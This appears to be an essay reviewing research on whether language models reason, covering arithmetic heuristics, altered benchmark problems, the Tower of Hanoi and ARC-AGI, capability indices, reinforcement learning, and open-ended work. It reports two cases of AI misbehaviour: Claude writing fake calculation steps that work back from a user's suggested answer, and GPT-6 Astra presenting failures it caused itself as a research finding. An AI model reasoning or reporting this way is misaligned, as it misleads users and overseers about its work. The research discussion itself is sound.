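*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", like the one in an Othello network, rather than a coherent procedure. Each arithmetic heuristic is a neuron that responds to a pattern and promotes the answers that fit it. One such neuron responds to problems whose result is between 4 and 6 and promotes the answer 5. The model gets the right answer when enough of these neurons promote it.

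Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is closer to a proper algorithm than it sounds. If the rough calculation narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The method will fail on longer sums unless the model can also work out the middle digits, whereas carrying, as taught in schools, works for numbers of any length.

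The heuristics can also be surprisingly general. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active even when nobody had asked the model to add anything, such as when it read astronomical tables or predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbering began in 1960. Replacing that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that large language models also use a version of the Clock algorithm as one way to add numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) leaves open the possibility that heuristics and exact calculation coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes finding a unified account of how such models do arithmetic as an open problem.

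### When the written reasoning is wrong

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, which differs from the one the researchers had just traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do it separately.

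A harder problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute internally. When a user claimed to have solved the whole problem by hand and got 4, the model wrote out steps that led to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the user's answer. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate it, and a misleading hint did not change the result.

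These few artificial examples do not establish how often written reasoning is false. Written reasoning can also help a model reach its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that suppressed a model's internal intermediate concepts. The model's scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The paper's interpretation is that the written working held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

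A passage in which a model appears to check its work, like those R1-Zero produced, is therefore weak evidence of checking until someone alters the passage or the model's internal activity and observes the effect. Such experiments may be more necessary for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

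### Retrieved answers and reused procedures

Another way to investigate a model's answer is to trace it back to the training documents. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two language models by estimating how much each document in a large sample of the training data had influenced a given answer. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer and mostly differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, these documents usually did not contain the answer. The same document tended to influence many problems of the same type, often because it demonstrated the procedure.

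This is fairly good evidence that the models were not just retrieving solutions, although the sample covered only a small part of the training data and could have missed some solutions. But people had written down the procedures the models used. The networks that learned modular addition had no such documents and still arrived at a trigonometric method. That problem, however, had a limited number of possible questions, and every training example came with the right answer.

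## Reasoning tests with altered or unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also test for memorisation without examining the network's internals, by changing a problem and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. A pupil who can work out the price of six apples can also work out the price of seven pencils. Changes like this should not affect a model that has learned the method, but a model that has learned particular examples should do worse as the problems become less similar to them.

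Researchers need altered or unfamiliar problems because of contamination, which means that a test's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. If a model was trained on much of the web, that data probably includes any test published beforehand, often with the answers.

### Probable answers and rare tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models, because they are trained mainly to predict the next word, would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list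 of words, it scored 97% when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. In one counting example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30, which is much more common in text, when there were 29.

The models also did worse on rare versions of a task. Ciphers that move letters 13 places are over 100 times as common online as ciphers that move them 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When McCoy and colleagues encoded the same sentence with a 12-place shift, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

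These results are a little less damning than they look. A model that decodes letters unreliably will get more messages right if it favours probable sentences, just as a person reading a smudged note usually does better by guessing words that make sense. The 13% score is also far above chance, since guessing would almost never produce the right improbable string of words. GPT-4 had evidently learned some of the method but applied it badly.

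A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. The gap reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

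### New numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a popular collection of about 8,000 school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new ones, as would be expected if the original questions had been in their training data. Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%, but GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

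That conclusion was stronger than the evidence for it. A model that can solve 85% of such problems could easily score 81% or 89% on a particular hundred of them. All the models were also tested on the same hundred original problems, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, most models would score lower on the new versions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that they were slightly easier, because the new versions contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those. A small model called phi-2 stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with sums and not with working out what to add.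 For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns. (A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and with 100 originals only a fairly large one would show up.)

In a second experiment, which Długosz and colleagues did not repeat, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that had no bearing on the answer. The results were much more striking than those of the first experiment. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

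| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The kiwi mistake is hard to excuse, but some other problems were ambiguous. One asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignored the donations, but the models subtracted them. A pupil might well do the same, since school problems rarely include irrelevant details. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with a pupil who understands mathematics, but gave no scores for real pupils.

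Newer models are better at ignoring such details, but not immune to them. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often a model wrongly changed its answer after receiving a piece of irrelevant information. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did so 36.2% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 0.9% of the time. GPT-5.1's confidence was less steady than its answers, since relevant information changed it only about 1.3 times as much as irrelevant information did. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered questions from a graduate economics exam, some with an irrelevant passage added. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered that of the others.

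### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, researchers at Apple, including several of those behind *GSM-Symbolic*, turned to puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, first pointed out another sign of contamination. People had scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower on it, perhaps because some of the 2024 problems were in their training data. (This cannot easily explain R1-Zero's improvement on the 2024 contest during training, because its pretraining data were the same throughout, although practice may have made it better at recalling solutions.)

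The most discussed of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The only way to free the largest disk is to move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The solver then moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

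M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles to test o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all reason at length before answering. They also compared the last two with versions that answer directly. The models had to write out the whole list of moves, and a program checked every one. Across the four puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better on the easiest problems, the reasoning versions did better on harder ones, and both scored close to zero on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine.

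Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than before, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus. One complaint was that long solutions exceed the limit on answer length. At roughly ten tokens a move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit cannot explain those failures. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some may have, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first error typically came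 around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also noted that small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This model would appear to collapse between five and ten disks, although it would choose each move equally well in puzzles of any size. Its first mistake would come, on average, at about move 100, which is roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found the first mistake with ten disks. They reply that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Claude's results are better evidence against a constant error rate, because its first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with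 ten. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

The most embarrassing objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues originally included such cases and counted them as failures. They have since removed them, and they point out that the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

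Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair point about the programs, but it also weakens their own test. If the models already knew the algorithm, and were given it in some of the trials, then they failed because they could not follow it for hundreds of steps without a mistake, and most people with a pencil would probably fail that way too.

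Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so answer length was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

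On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. One pair can ferry all the others across, so the solution repeats a simple pattern. The model did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

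### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that tests of skill don't measure intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a chess program that beats everyone after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon.

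His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. ARC Prize counts actions because a player who needs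 fewer has learned from less experience.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were very low in 2025. AI Stats lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% in May and GPT-5 at 9.9% in August. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how much had changed by the second half of 2026:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
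| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change in how the models were tested. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. At different levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with those two settings enabled.

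ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each run, because efficiency is part of what it wants to measure. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run used actions efficiently but was expensive, at $18,817. People received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The cost of the GPT-6 Astra run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, before bonuses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, competition entries can spend far less on computing: $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

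### General ability, search or practice

A system can search for the rule behind a grid puzzle by proposing many rules, trying each on the example pairs and discarding those that fail. Its designers can also train it beforehand on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished puzzles, which prevents them from memorising the answers but doesn't prevent them from being trained on puzzles in the same format.

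The competition results suggest that these methods can achieve high scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. The winner was a specialised program that runs offline, so a system can evidently score above 90% without broader abilities.

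The large models are not specialised in this way, but their scores on the grid puzzles did not carry over to the games. Inkling 2 Small got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That gap would be surprising if ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to pick up new skills. The standard set-up may explain some of it, since it lowered even GPT-6 Astra's score, but Astra still reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with that set-up. The grid puzzles probably measure a real ability to infer rules, though one that works best on material the model has practised.

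Blind search is a poor explanation of success on ARC-AGI-3, because random attempts use up actions. At its highest effort setting, with its earlier reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes show how it did this, recording the position of each object, the effect of each control and the order of its planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. This is a world model in the sense used earlier, which GPT-6 Astra built during the game from its own experiments.

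ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games. The result is therefore more significant than another high score would be.

The result does not settle whether GPT-6 is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition, which also accounts for prior knowledge and practice. The model was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and possibly on similar games. People have advantages too, including years of handling objects and, often, of playing video games. Nobody has a good way to compare these advantages. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

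### How much a failure or a pass shows

People also make mistakes when a problem's appearance changes. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. But when the cards stand for drinkers, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child. Both versions have the same logic, so most people have not learned that logic by the standard that researchers apply to models.

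A model's failure on an altered problem is good evidence that it lacks a fully general method, but only weak evidence that it reasons worse than people, unless people have taken the same test and done better. *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking* did not test people, which makes their broadest conclusions hard to support. Failure on the kiwi problem is stronger evidence, since most adults would surely get it right.

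A failure may also be caused by the test set-up instead of the model. GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% partly reflects a set-up that discarded most of its reasoning between moves, so it doesn't measure only the model's ability to learn new games.

Passing an altered problem or a hidden puzzle rules out recall of that exact problem, but not practice on the same type of problem. A type of test stays unfamiliar only until companies begin to train for it. ARC-AGI-3 was about four months old when GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and about six months old when GPT-6 scored 99.9%. Better general ability, better memory settings and practice on similar games could each have contributed to that rise, and the scores don't show how much each one did. Practice would be a less likely explanation if the model had finished training before anyone published a test of that type.

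## Which abilities improve together

If better prediction signals better reasoning, models that predict text better should also do better on reasoning tests. Researchers can compare many existing models to see which abilities tend to go together. To test whether improving one ability improves another, they can change one part of a model's training and see what else changes.

### Prediction loss and test scores

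*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison and covers 31 models. Its title refers to compression because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program can store a text by giving short codes to words the model rates as likely and long codes to unlikely ones. The shortest possible total length of these codes, in bits, equals the model's total prediction loss on the text. Because models split text into tokens differently, Huang and colleagues measured loss per character. At 0.6 bits per character, a 1,000-character page takes up 600 bits.

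The researchers measured each model's loss on roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They also averaged each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models with a lower loss tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.93 between loss and average score. A straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of about 3 points, and it fitted models from different companies, with different designs and training data.

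However, the strength of the relationship depended on the text used to measure loss. Loss on code was a much weaker predictor of scores on knowledge tests, and loss on web pages was a much weaker predictor of scores in mathematics. A single ability that improved everything equally would not produce this pattern.

The study also covered only pretrained models with no further training, because further training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. This limits the study's relevance to current systems. For example, R1-Zero's large gain in contest mathematics came from a training stage that did not aim to lower prediction loss. The relation between loss and reasoning scores also does not extend to people, who predict tokens worse than a tiny model that cannot do school mathematics. Loss is a good signal of reasoning scores only among pretrained models of similar kinds.

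### One ability or a shared cause

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single hidden quantity that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. Language models show the same pattern. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found about 80% for a different set of models and tests. But *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the scores of 29 models better than a single factor did.

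The common factor behind correlated test scores need not be an ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not increase their shoe size. For language models, model size and the amount of training could have the same effect as age. If two test scores each have a correlation of 0.95 with training compute, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will still be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

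Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between the general factor and model size, so size cannot fully explain the factor. The amount and quality of the training data could account for much of the rest. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of a few originals, and copies tend to have the same strengths, so the 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 independently built models would.

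For forecasting test scores, it often doesn't matter whether they rise together because of a general reasoning ability or because of extra training data. If companies keep increasing whatever drives all the scores, the scores will keep rising together. The cause matters for abilities that the tests leave out, such as thinking of a new hypothesis, because a general reasoning ability would probably help with those too, whereas extra training data might not.

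### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, chosen so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the published results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above that should score 88%, and one 10 points below it 12%. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

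In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Scores can change as Epoch adds results. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in an earlier analysis to 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026).

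The formula assigns each model a single ability, so the index cannot be evidence that models have only one. Separate indices for different fields show some of the differences that a single index hides. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 gets 167. These differences are real but small compared with the rise since 2024, as one would expect if a common cause raises most scores and each company's choices add some variation.

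### Adding code to the training data

Changing the training data gives better evidence of transfer because researchers can keep everything else nearly the same. Developers have long suspected that learning to predict computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language, since a program sets out a procedure step by step.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere tested whether training on code also improves reasoning in ordinary language. They pretrained small models on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, the best mixture improved reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% in relative terms, which would take a score of 50% to about 54%. Performance on code improved far more, rising twelvefold.

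Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that training on more code made models better at arithmetic and at tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but worse at some tasks that depend on grammar or on knowledge of the world. In both studies, improving one kind of prediction helped mainly with tasks that have a similar structure. Both used small models, and the effect may differ in large ones.

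### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has raised reasoning scores far more than training on code has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliably produce solutions they could already find occasionally.

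They gave each model many tries at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 256, this is about 92%. A model that nearly always fails on a single try can therefore still have the solution within reach. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the easier one but stops it from ever solving the harder one:

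| | Chance of success in one try | Chance of at least one success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, before training | 20% | nearly 100% |
| Harder problem, before training | 1% | 92% |
| Average before training | 10.5% | 96% |
| Easier problem, after training | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Harder problem, after training | 0% | 0% |
| Average after training | 45% | 50% |

Training more than quadruples the average for a single try but nearly halves the average for 256 tries.

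Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one in 128 tries. In another experiment, the success rate for single tries rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved in 256 tries fell. The original model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions.

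Distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, had a different effect. The one distilled model tested beat the original model however many tries each was given, so it had gained solutions that the original rarely or never found.

One objection is that a model given many tries can guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that most of the hardest problems had at least one sound solution. But when Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a try as successful only if another model also judged the reasoning correct, the reinforcement-trained model stayed ahead however many tries both models had. Luck probably doesn't explain the programming results, though, because a program is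 very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems and found that it could solve some that the original failed at every try. It improved most where the original had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what the original could do if the problems are given in a planned order, or curriculum.

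A model can also produce new solutions by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten million tries. If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 60% of the time, although it has learned no new step. Yuan and colleagues found something similar in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model some simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. It could also combine operations in a different kind of task, provided it already knew them individually.

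Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems right for the training they studied, but it does not establish a general limit. The claim that a solution was already "in" the original model is also hard to refute, because a language model assigns some probability to every text. If that probability is one in a million, it would take about 3 million tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the solution, so calling it an existing ability is not very informative.

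### Against ranking intelligence on one line

An index such as the ECI ranks models on a single scale of ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can't be ranked this way. They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to list and weight them, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

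On this view, using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because human abilities are an odd mix too. People learn languages easily but have trouble with abstract logic, and their working memory is very small. They would do rather poorly on a set of tasks chosen to suit dolphins.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people are unintelligent. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ test score can show whether a system has general intelligence.

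The argument about weights works well for systems with different strengths. Whether GPT-6 Astra ranks above Fable 5.1, for example, depends on how much mathematics counts relative to software. But a system that is better than another at everything ranks higher under any weighting, and a current model is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Comparing a model with a person is much harder, because each can do things the other cannot.

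Their conclusion about single tests also depends on how strongly abilities correlate. They rely on animal research and on psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills are largely separate, a view many intelligence researchers dispute. Language models' scores on different standard tests are strongly correlated. A model's success or failure on one task is therefore some evidence of how it will do on other tasks of the kinds those tests cover, but weaker evidence for tasks unlike them.

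### Jagged ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. A model may solve advanced mathematics problems but fail at a primary school one, or answer a question correctly but get it wrong when somebody rewords it.

Mitchell thinks benchmark scores hide how jagged AI abilities are. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A network from 2018 classified skin lesions accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. She attributes the jaggedness largely to language models learning by passively predicting text, whereas people have bodies and desires, and learn by intervening in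 the world.

Her claim is compatible with the strong correlations between tests, because correlations compare the average scores of many models, while jaggedness concerns which individual problems one model gets wrong. If a new model scores 95% on both arithmetic and geometry where the old one scored 80%, the two abilities have improved together. A user still cannot tell which 5% of problems the new model will get wrong, and some of them may be easy.

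Several of her examples involve old models. Newer ones are much better at ignoring irrelevant details, but they still make odd errors. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, to run a small experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

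### Checkable and open-ended work

Reinforcement learning works best with a fast, reliable checker, so models should improve most at tasks that have one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A program can check the answer to a verifiable task, such as a calculation, but an open-ended task, such as choosing what to research next, needs somebody's judgement.

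Hong and colleagues at Epoch gave models real tasks from their office and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores still did not meet the standard for employees.

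METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also added tasks that depend on judgement to its tests, with results presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

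By contrast, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index consists of 240 freelance projects that people had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the paid human's. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed work.

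Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of freelance projects, about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra. No program can check whether an animation is good enough for a client, so this is strong evidence that progress extends beyond checkable tasks. However, the client has already decided what needs making, so these projects test professional skill more than the ability to find a question worth asking.

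### Whether the gap is closing

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On one benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Another benchmark compares models' ratings of conceptual arguments with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Building such benchmarks requires turning judgement into a score, so Todd's examples probably leave out the work that is hardest to measure.

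A constant delay can also look like a widening gap. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months for both checkable and open-ended work, and that open-ended work is two years, or six doublings, behind. When models can do checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours, they can do open-ended tasks that take 1 hour. A year later, the figures are 512 hours and 8 hours. The difference has grown from 63 hours to 504, but open-ended work is still two years behind.

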